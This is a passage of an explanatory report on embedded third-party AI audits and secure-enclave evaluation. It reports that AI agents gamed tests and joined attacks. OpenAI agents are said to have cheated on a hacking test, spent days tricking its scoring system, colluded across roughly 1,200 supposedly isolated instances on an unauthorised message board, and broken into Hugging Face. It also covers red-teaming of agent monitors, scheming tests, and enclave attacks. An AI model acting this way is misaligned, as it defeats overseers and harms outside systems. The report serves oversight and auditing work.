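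In March 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of an AI developer. One employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The visit uncovered several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about, including one that METR described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

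The next case began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation under contract to METR, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that can't be trusted.

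The investigators read records of what the agents had written and done. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents helped one another through an unauthorised message board. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 of them joined it. Without the investigation, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own explanation of why its agents did this.

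The investigators worked under considerable limits. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues give the dates as 26 June to 13 July, so the scope may have been somewhat wider. Both accounts give 13 July as the end date, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report for the days after the attack. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators also could not question the model involved or directly inspect data from the computer systems it ran on. The team had so much material to read that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

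Being inside the company did help. The investigators asked OpenAI's staff how they had put the datasets together, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved too limited. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation would require running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Investigators would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model, so they could describe what the agents did in July but could not test which change in the setup would have stopped them.

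A second team, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, was at OpenAI that summer from 21 July to 11 August. They tried to find weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could switch the monitoring off or get around it. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the pair could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, along with the monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

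The pair found several new vulnerabilities. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and the public account of 22 October is much shorter. Keeping most of the report private is reasonable here, since a detailed list of gaps would help an attacker and perhaps a misbehaving agent. But the review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, without the changes OpenAI was already making, so the public account described the system as it had been three months earlier.

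By comparison, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only documents can find a weak argument, but they have little chance of discovering that a monitor doesn't work as the report describes.

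### Anthropic's pledge and what followed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The company reported its first step on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and they work on company hardware in a company workspace. Anthropic has no veto over the published risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

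The comparison with the company's own risk assessors is a better standard than "employee-like" alone, because employees' access varies a great deal. It also gives METR a benchmark for judging refusals, since Anthropic has to explain why METR can't open a file that a risk assessor at Anthropic can.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

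On 5 November, about three weeks after the embedded team started, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its own research. The report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some of the evidence may have come from the new access, but the report can't be attributed to embedding alone, because METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. The report does show that an evaluator with people inside Anthropic can publish a finding that alarms the public.

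### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced its first agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of most of the work, and Transluce states its own terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI has agreed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | In the first stage, selected models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring records and some researchers |
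| Goodfire | How models work internally during training, to find faults and misalignment | Models' internal signals, which it will study on its own software platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

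The four arrangements differ in purpose. Apollo has a team of six for four months and plans two public reports. Goodfire is writing mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, but it will also publish some of what it learns. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a training run that it and OpenAI have already chosen. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

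Transluce planned to begin its six-week pilot in early December. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI has already kept Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

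### OpenAI's rules for assessors on site

OpenAI published protocols with the announcement, and the assessors' own accounts show how the main rules work.

The first set of rules covers the *on-site environment*. Assessors work in OpenAI's offices, on devices and infrastructure that the company provides. Transluce can bring some of its own tests and software, which reduces its dependence on tools OpenAI picked, but it can't take the models away to run them elsewhere.

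*Scoping* determines what the assessors may look at. Transluce and OpenAI agree on an initial scope, and Transluce can ask to widen it as the work goes on. An assessor who finds something odd in week two can therefore try to follow it up, which a fixed list of documents would not allow. But OpenAI, whose conduct is in question, decides whether to widen the scope, and six weeks leave little time to contest a refusal.

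For *oversight*, the last resort is the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Charnock and colleagues would send especially serious concerns to a government body if every option inside the company had failed.

The rules on *employee discussions* are the most restrictive. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo may talk to. NPR reports that if someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. OpenAI also has a process, called *attestation*, for giving the formal confirmation Apollo may need before publishing what employees say.

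A company has some reason for such a list, which stops an assessor from collecting trade secrets from staff at will and keeps gossip out of the report. But it also prevents the conversations for which embedding is most useful. An engineer who thinks her manager is hiding a failed test can't quietly tell the assessor sitting nearby, because OpenAI would hear about the approach first. She would need unusual courage to come forward, since in October the company had dismissed three safety researchers over what they allegedly shared with METR. One solution would be to let any employee speak in confidence to the board's safety committee, which could pass the concern on to the assessors without the employee's name.

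Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues and had no Slack.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Before the pilot began, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out what Apollo wanted to test. It lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. The first is that training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. The second is that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, and the third is that the model never attempted it during internal use. The fourth is that if the model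 did reason about subversion, somebody would detect it. OpenAI's description of the pilot contained nearly the same four claims.

In early December, Alex Meinke of Apollo complained that OpenAI had reduced all this to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen of OpenAI replied that Meinke had mischaracterised the *initial* access OpenAI was offering. Faisal reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

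Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, the group wrote that the access "is less than what OpenAI promised in their announcement" and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

In its announcement, OpenAI promised Apollo access to "selected public and unreleased models" in the first stage, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. That is more than one part of one model's training, which counts against reconciling the two accounts by reading "initial" to mean that OpenAI would start small and add more later. Chen disputed Meinke's description, but in his quoted reply he didn't say what Apollo would see instead.

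The four claims show why scope matters. Records from one part of training could reveal whether that part rewarded subversion, but they provide almost no evidence of whether a model attempted it during internal use, because that happens elsewhere and later. If a model made ten such attempts in a year, an assessor who saw a random 5% of its activity would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing them all. If she saw 30%, that chance would fall to about 3%. If the developer chose which 5% she saw, she couldn't calculate that chance.

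Even with narrow access, Apollo could disprove OpenAI's claim that there were no attempts by finding a single clear one, but finding none would provide little reassurance. A report of no attempts in one part of one model's training would be accurate but easy to misread, so Apollo has good reason to object to the limits on its access now instead of in a footnote later.

Apollo accepted the pilot's terms even though it had said earlier that they fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). As of 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still talking.

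### How much the auditors saw by being there

The two reviews of monitoring systems are the best evidence for embedding auditors. In both, outsiders found weaknesses that the company's own staff had missed, and to find them they needed to know how the company's systems fitted together. A tester who can only send questions to a model would never encounter the monitoring system. A copy built for remote testing might not have the same faults, and the tester would have trouble checking whether it matched the original.

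It is less clear how much depended on being in the building. OpenAI could in principle have given Rein and Kaufman the same code and interviews over a secure connection. Nobody has compared on-site and remote teams working on the same system with the same permissions, so the case for physical presence relies on plausible arguments and the evaluators' own accounts. The strongest argument may be about security, since OpenAI might never have shown its internal code to two people working in their own offices, even if they could have done the work there.

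The early visits were also short. METR's employee had about 15 working days at Anthropic, the Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 between them on site, and the pair who examined OpenAI's monitoring had about 32. Together that is about 65 working days, whereas Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 over four months. Time seriously constrained the summer's investigations, but Apollo's team will instead be constrained by what OpenAI lets it see.

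Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because developers often change their models and internal systems. Continuous assessment would address the problem of findings being three months old when they appear. But it would also keep the same few evaluators working beside the same engineers for years. The nuclear commission tries to solve that problem by rotating its inspectors, but there may not be enough qualified AI evaluators to do the same.

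### Whether fear of leaks explains the limits

A fear of leaks would explain some of OpenAI's restrictions. Slack conversations at an AI company mix training methods, personal messages and plans for unreleased products. Screening the assessors and requiring them to use company devices also protects secrets.

Secrecy explains other limits less well. An investigator who has read a week of the agents' transcripts would learn few extra trade secrets from the following week's, which would mainly show how the company responded. It is also not obvious why investigators on OpenAI's premises could not question the model involved in the Hugging Face attack, when the company let two other outsiders read its internal code that same summer. There could be a good reason other than secrecy, such as the danger or expense of running a model that had just taken part in a break-in.

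Anthropic's arrangement with METR is further evidence that concern about leaks doesn't fully explain how much access developers give auditors. Anthropic competes for the same customers as OpenAI and has comparable secrets to lose, yet it gave six outsiders nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. Having worked with METR on several earlier reviews may have made it more comfortable doing so. OpenAI's plan to expand its pilots later is consistent with the same gradual approach.

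Embedded auditors pose other risks to developers. An auditor may discover that a safeguard failed after the company had publicly praised it. Her notes could also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Interviews also take engineers away from other work. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would give little assurance.

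They also propose a rule that would make the motives easier to tell apart. A developer would have to give evaluators whatever they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and it would have to tell them that reason. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce does not go that far, but Transluce's report will list the requests OpenAI refused. Fear of leaks will be a convincing explanation if those are mostly requests for training methods, but much less convincing if OpenAI shares its training methods and withholds the results of tests that its models failed.

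## Running tests inside secure hardware

Testing a model on the developer's computers exposes the auditor's questions to the developer, and testing it on the auditor's own computers exposes the weights to the auditor. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a problem of mutual privacy, and secure enclaves are meant to solve it.

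### How an enclave hides data from the computer's owner

Encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent over the internet, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work with it, and whoever runs the computer can then read it in memory. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says this is one reason some organisations hesitate to process sensitive data on computers rented from a cloud company.

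A secure enclave is an isolated area of a computer. The processor keeps the enclave's memory encrypted even while a program is using it, so the data is readable only inside the chip. Early enclaves were too small for AI models, but newer ones can hold a whole operating system. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models) to support enclaves.

As *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signatures. The chip also creates a separate key for encrypting memory each time an enclave starts, and destroys that key when the enclave stops. A technician at the cloud company who copied the memory should get only scrambled data.

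### How the hardware shows which program is running

Encrypting memory doesn't let an auditor check what the computer does with her questions. The developer could falsely claim to be using an enclave, or run a program in the enclave that sends her questions out. Remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code running inside the enclave, addresses the first problem directly and helps with the second.

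The statement contains a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of a program changes its fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same one. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes the fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. If *H* is the hash function and *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are the layers, from the lowest-level software up to the test program, the running fingerprint after layer *i* is

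*m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁, *L*ᵢ).

The final value depends on every layer, so tampering with the operating system would change it even if the test program stayed the same.

The chip signs a report containing this fingerprint, a random number that the auditor has just sent, and a new public key that the enclave created when it started. The random number proves that the report is not a copy from an earlier, honest session. The public key lets the auditor encrypt her questions so that only this enclave can read them. She sends them only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the one she expected.

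To know which fingerprint to expect, the auditor needs the program's source code and a way to turn it into exactly the same file that the enclave runs, which programmers call a reproducible build. Without this, the fingerprint shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. She can't do this for the chip's built-in software, which the manufacturer keeps secret, so she has to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

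Attestation confirms which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. If the auditor approves a program with a hidden instruction to email her questions to the developer, the hardware will still sign the report.

### A mutually private test, step by step

Suppose a developer claims that its new model, even without refusal training, can't answer many hard questions about making a virus more dangerous. The auditor has 400 such questions and an answer key, which are themselves hazardous. Both sides need to know how many questions the model got right, but the auditor doesn't need to see the weights and the developer doesn't need to see the questions. A simplified version of the procedure in Trask, Messing and colleagues' report would go like this.

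| Step | What the developer can see | What the auditor can see | What the computer's operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides read and approve the program that runs the model and the program that marks its answers | Both programs, but no questions | Both programs, but no weights | Nothing |
| One side starts the enclave, the hardware signs its report, and both sides check it | The report | The report | That an enclave is running |
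| The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave and sends them | Its own weights | That the upload took place | Scrambled data and its size |
| The auditor encrypts the questions and answer key and sends them | That the upload took place | Her own questions | Scrambled data and its size |
| The model answers the questions and the program marks them | No questions or answers | No weights or answers | Running time and use of power |
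| The enclave releases the number of correct answers | The number, if the two sides have agreed on this | The number | An encrypted message |
| The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key | That the test is over | That the test is over | An empty machine |

Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, but gets no other special powers. The two sides should still agree to record every start. Otherwise a developer could run the test on several versions of its model and report only the best result. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Trask, Messing and colleagues, found that one leading AI company had tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer.

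The two sides can write and debug their programs using a stand-in model and made-up questions. These have the same format as the real material but don't reveal its contents.

Letting the auditor and developer read each other's programs could also expose any trade secrets in the program that runs the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting the developer hide parts of that program. The software then checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor can hide parts of her marking program in the same way.

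The approved list protects the auditor's questions, but it doesn't show that her result is sound. Hidden code that only adds and multiplies could still make the model more cautious than the version customers use. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and changed how the cars ran during it. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it knows the model it is uploading will be tested. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence that this model is the one customers use, such as a cryptographic commitment, in which the developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights beforehand.

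### A first trial with nothing to hide

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tried such a procedure with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the set-up in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The institute and Anthropic each had a server for their own material. A third computer, in Microsoft's cloud, contained an enclave that combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100. OpenMined's PySyft software passed the code between them and recorded each side's approval.

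The model and the questions were both public. GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's own models. The questions were five rows from CAMEL-bio, a collection of biology questions and answers. A researcher wrote the test with the help of invented data, both organisations approved it, and the enclave ran it and sent the researcher the result.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the time writing, reading and approving the code. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say that the run took "under two hours", which is true but could suggest that computation took most of the time.

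The pilot showed that a government body and an AI company could agree on a computation and make the hardware enforce the agreement. It did not show whether an AI company would put a valuable model into an enclave. The pilot used GPT-2, which anyone can download, so Anthropic's security staff didn't have to decide whether they trusted the enclave. GPT-2 is also small enough to fit easily on one chip, with 1.5 billion weights in its largest version, while the biggest models need many chips. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could reveal something about the model.

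The setup also did not keep everything secret. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which was harmless for GPT-2 but would not be for a new Claude model. According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not its questions.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work testing leading models in enclaves, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*.

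### Google's trial with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which Google needed to protect the model's private weights and the testers needed to protect their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the tests to an exam that students can't see in advance. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes auditing, ran one test using questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. These questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test using its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

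Both tests ran in Google's cloud. For the MLCommons questions, at least, AVERI received the model's encrypted answers from the enclave rather than just one number, then decrypted them and had its own staff judge them. This was sensible, since people may need to read a harmful answer to decide how harmful it is. Google lost little, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was a public product whose answers any customer could see. But the answers had to stay hidden from Google because they would have revealed the questions.

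The technical report supports a weaker claim than Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." AVERI could not inspect all the code in Google's program for running the model, or limit all of it to approved operations, because the program contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much engineering work to remove. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, although its source code is public. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

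AVERI therefore relied on Google to write the code and run the computers honestly, and to vouch for what was running on them. If Google had set out to read the questions, AVERI might not have found out. The arrangement protects better against accidental training on the questions, because they didn't pass through Google's ordinary systems. Such accidents may be common. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues (2024) that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

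The trial still went further than the one in 2024. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the use of real confidential material as the milestone the earlier pilot had missed. But Flash Lite is the small, cheap version of a 2025 model, and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory could run it. Trask, Messing and colleagues give no scores or measurement of the slowdown. They all work for organisations that took part, and include Miles Brundage of AVERI, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. An attempt by outside security researchers to extract the questions would be more convincing than another successful run.

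Trask, Messing and colleagues think the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. They would like something as simple as the padlock that web browsers have used to mark a secure connection. The US standards agency, NIST, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between possible and existing infrastructure for secure auditing.

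### How much slower and dearer

The reported costs vary enormously, mainly because some enclaves work only with ordinary processors and others include GPUs.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested the less favourable case, an enclave that could not use a GPU. The Cambridge researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model from Meta, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and asked it 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, against 202 for the same model on a GPU without an enclave. At those speeds, a test that needs ten million tokens would take about nine weeks in the enclave and 14 hours on the GPU.

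Schnabl and colleagues write in their summary that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the ratio is about 48 at the paper's own prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The 21.7 figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers expected an enclave with a GPU to greatly reduce the extra cost, perhaps to five times the normal price.

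They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. Their design lets the enclave certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, so that an audit of one can stand in for an audit of the other. But the two may still behave differently. If compression lowers a model's score on dangerous skills by a similar amount, an audit of the compressed model will understate the danger of the original.

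Enclaves that include GPUs lose much less speed. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the loss below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 description of its own product, not from their trial. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, measured a loss of about 7% for ordinary use of GLM-5.1, a public Chinese model with around 744 billion weights. That would add about 40 minutes to a ten-hour test.

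| Trial | Model | Hardware | Extra time or cost | Real secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion weights | Nvidia H100 | Not measured | No |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | Ordinary processor | About 110 times slower and 48 times dearer than a GPU | No |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | Eight Nvidia H200s | About 7% for answers alone, 33% when also recording internal signals | No |
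| Google DeepMind and evaluators, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size unpublished | One Nvidia H100 | Not reported | Yes |

None of the four trials used a model that was both large and secret. Pour Demain has shown that a large model can run in an enclave, and Google has used a secret one. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would just fit on eight H200s, which together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues expect larger models to need groups of protected computers joined by encrypted connections, and they name this as their next step.

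Developers have their own reason to pay for some of this. According to the evaluation company Irregular, an influential report on protecting weights by the research organisation RAND strongly recommends enclaves for models that a hostile state might steal. Irregular has published a paper with Anthropic on how to run models in enclaves. If a developer already served its customers from enclaves, it could run an auditor's test in one at little extra cost.

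Secure hardware could also prove to customers that they are using the audited model. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes the audit result in a public log, together with fingerprints of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and does not run the model if they differ. The customer receives a signed statement that the answer came from the audited model. This would prevent a developer from swapping models after the audit, but only for customers it serves from enclaves.

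### Checking a "verifiable clean room"

Pour Demain ran its experiment on a commercial product from Tinfoil, a company that rents out computing in enclaves. On Tinfoil's website, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*) call the result a "verifiable clean room", in which an auditor and a developer can run an agreed test without trusting each other. The measurements are useful and unusually detailed, but the page is also an advertisement, and several of its claims need qualifying.

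An enclave can report the fingerprint of the weights loaded into it. Auditors can know that these are the correct weights, as claimed, only if they also have a trustworthy fingerprint of the model in public use. The weights may never leave the enclave, as is also claimed, but the developer could still be exposed, because the auditor in this case wanted to record the model's activations (its internal signals) as well as see its answers.

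Much of a model consists of steps that multiply an incoming list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to give *y* = *Wx*. Someone who recorded *x* and *y* for enough different inputs could work out *W* by solving linear equations. A table with 10,000 columns would require about 10,000 records, which 20 pages of text might provide. Rounding and the large number of tables would make this harder, but if the enclave releases activations such as *x* and *y* freely, the weights can gradually leak too. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave, and the developer's protection depends on how well those limits work.

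The headline figure also understates how much recording activations slows the test. Most of the slowdown comes from the recording tool, which makes the processor and the GPU exchange many more messages, each of which an enclave has to encrypt. In the timings that McCann-Sayles and Verma print in full, which differ slightly from those for GLM-5.1, moving the same recording into an enclave increased the time from 1.567 to 2.168 seconds, or 38%. Ordinary use of the model without an enclave took 0.445 seconds, so recording activations in an enclave took almost five times as long. This delay would be acceptable for most audits, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think that a better recording tool could avoid part of it.

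A developer or auditor considering such a product should ask who owns the computers, who checks the attestation, whether outsiders can rebuild the software, and exactly what information may leave the secure hardware. The product is verifiable only if the customer can check these answers without relying on the seller.

### When the developer holds the machine

An enclave is supposed to protect data even from the computer's owner. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats this protection if the attacker has physical access to the server. The attack is cheap and fairly simple, and it works against the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). It can expose private signing keys, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that it also breaks the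 attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which depends on the main processor's enclave. Other teams had already attacked older hardware in a similar way.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. AMD said the same and had no plans for countermeasures. The Hacker News (2025) adds that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research, and that software defences would probably be expensive.

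This position is reasonable for most customers of a large cloud company. They mainly fear hackers and other customers, who can't walk into the data centre. The cloud company could attack its own servers, but it has little to gain from one customer's data and would lose a lot of business if anyone found out. Trask, Messing and colleagues rely on a similar argument, that a cloud company would have to conspire with the chip maker to break an enclave. TEE.fail suggests that the cloud company could break one alone by tampering with its own hardware.

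In an audit, the enclave may have to keep the auditor's questions secret from a developer who has physical access to the server. A developer with its own data centre could try to read the questions from a server there. A stolen signing key would be worse, because the developer could use it to make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. The auditor would receive a convincing report and send her questions to a computer the developer could read, and the developer might send back a made-up score. The key could come from a different computer, so guarding the one meant to run the test isn't enough, if it is guarded only on the day of the test.

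If the auditor held the machine, the weights would be at risk instead. The best place is probably a data centre that neither side owns, as in the 2024 pilot, where Microsoft provided the machine. The auditor and the developer could both inspect the server beforehand, lock it in a sealed cabinet and keep it on camera until the test ended. They should also accept attestation only from chips on a list that the data centre has drawn up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that engineers still have to develop.

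*TRUCE* (2024) describes two alternative designs for private testing, one in which everyone trusts a neutral host's computers and another in which an enclave takes the host's place. Given the physical attacks on enclaves, it makes more sense to use both. The host keeps people away from the hardware, and the enclave keeps the host's staff and any hackers away from the data.

Both sides also have to trust the chip maker, which could have made a mistake or built in a backdoor to the data. Baker and colleagues consider untrusted suppliers a severe problem for agreements between rival states. An American auditor and developer may worry less about Nvidia, but Nvidia also signed the White House accord and is to hire its own auditor. A test of an Nvidia model on Nvidia hardware would depend on Nvidia's honesty, even though Nvidia is the company being audited.

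Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that a developer faking the result would have to defeat the security of every product. But each enclave would hold the model's weights and the test questions, so a flaw in any one product could leak both. The repetition makes sense if a false result would be worse than a leak, which may be true when the model is old and the auditor is about to retire the questions.

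*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a purpose-built device that would guarantee to both parties that only the result of an evaluation leaves the device. The device would still need a maker both parties trust and a building where neither could tamper with it.

### What a single number leaves out

The less information the enclave releases, the less anyone can steal through it. In the virus example, it releases a number from 0 to 400, which carries less than nine bits of information. At that rate, copying a trillion weights of one byte each would take more than 900 billion runs. A dishonest auditor couldn't take the model this way, but she could still use one score to learn some small fact about it, so the developer has to read the marking program.

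A narrow output also hides mistakes. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the compressed model scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test with unreadable answers counted as wrong and 57.4% with them left out, so the marking program couldn't read about one answer in ten. In a test of dangerous skills, the same fault would make a model look safer than it was, and an auditor who received only the total would not know. The auditor should ask the enclave to release the number of unreadable answers too, and try the marking program on a public model first.

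Auditors can't write tests in advance for much of what they want to find out. An investigator might read a strange answer, change the question, look at the model's reasoning and then ask for an older version to compare. In an enclave, each new idea may require new code and a new approval. If every round took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, she could complete 17 in an eight-hour day. With a larger model and lawyers involved, she might complete only one a day. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could ask OpenAI's staff for more transcripts, but an enclave would have let them query only the transcripts already loaded into it.

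Testing AI agents adds another risk, because agents use websites, email and other programs, and every connection that makes the test more realistic could also leak the questions or the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of hacking skills safer, since a model that altered its own test environment would change the enclave's fingerprint and stop the test. But they also say that the enclave fingerprints each layer as it loads. Catching a later change would require additional software that kept checking, and a model that is good at hacking might attack that software too.

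The most developed answer is to approve a set of tools instead of a single test. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a standard set of tools for examining a model's internal signals inside an enclave, with controls on how much information leaves. An auditor could use the tools in any order and follow up on what she found. The paper calls the underlying hardware ready for use, which is fair for ordinary cloud customers but optimistic if the developer owns the building that houses it. The tools are still only a design and have yet to be built and tested.

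An auditor who keeps her tests secret also loses some of the developer's help. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff on an early test of one of the company's models by the organisation now called METR. After reading the final report, the staff realised that they could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can help by sharing more about its model, and that an auditor's independence may be worth some duplicated work. The auditor could also show the developer a few retired questions and ask how to get the model's best answers, while keeping the questions still in use for the enclave.

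## Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A developer can compute a cryptographic proof that a statement about its model is true, and anyone with an ordinary computer can check the proof without seeing the model. Unlike a test in a secure enclave, this does not require trusting the chip maker or whoever guards the machine. However, making the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so enclaves are still faster.

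### Fixing the model in advance

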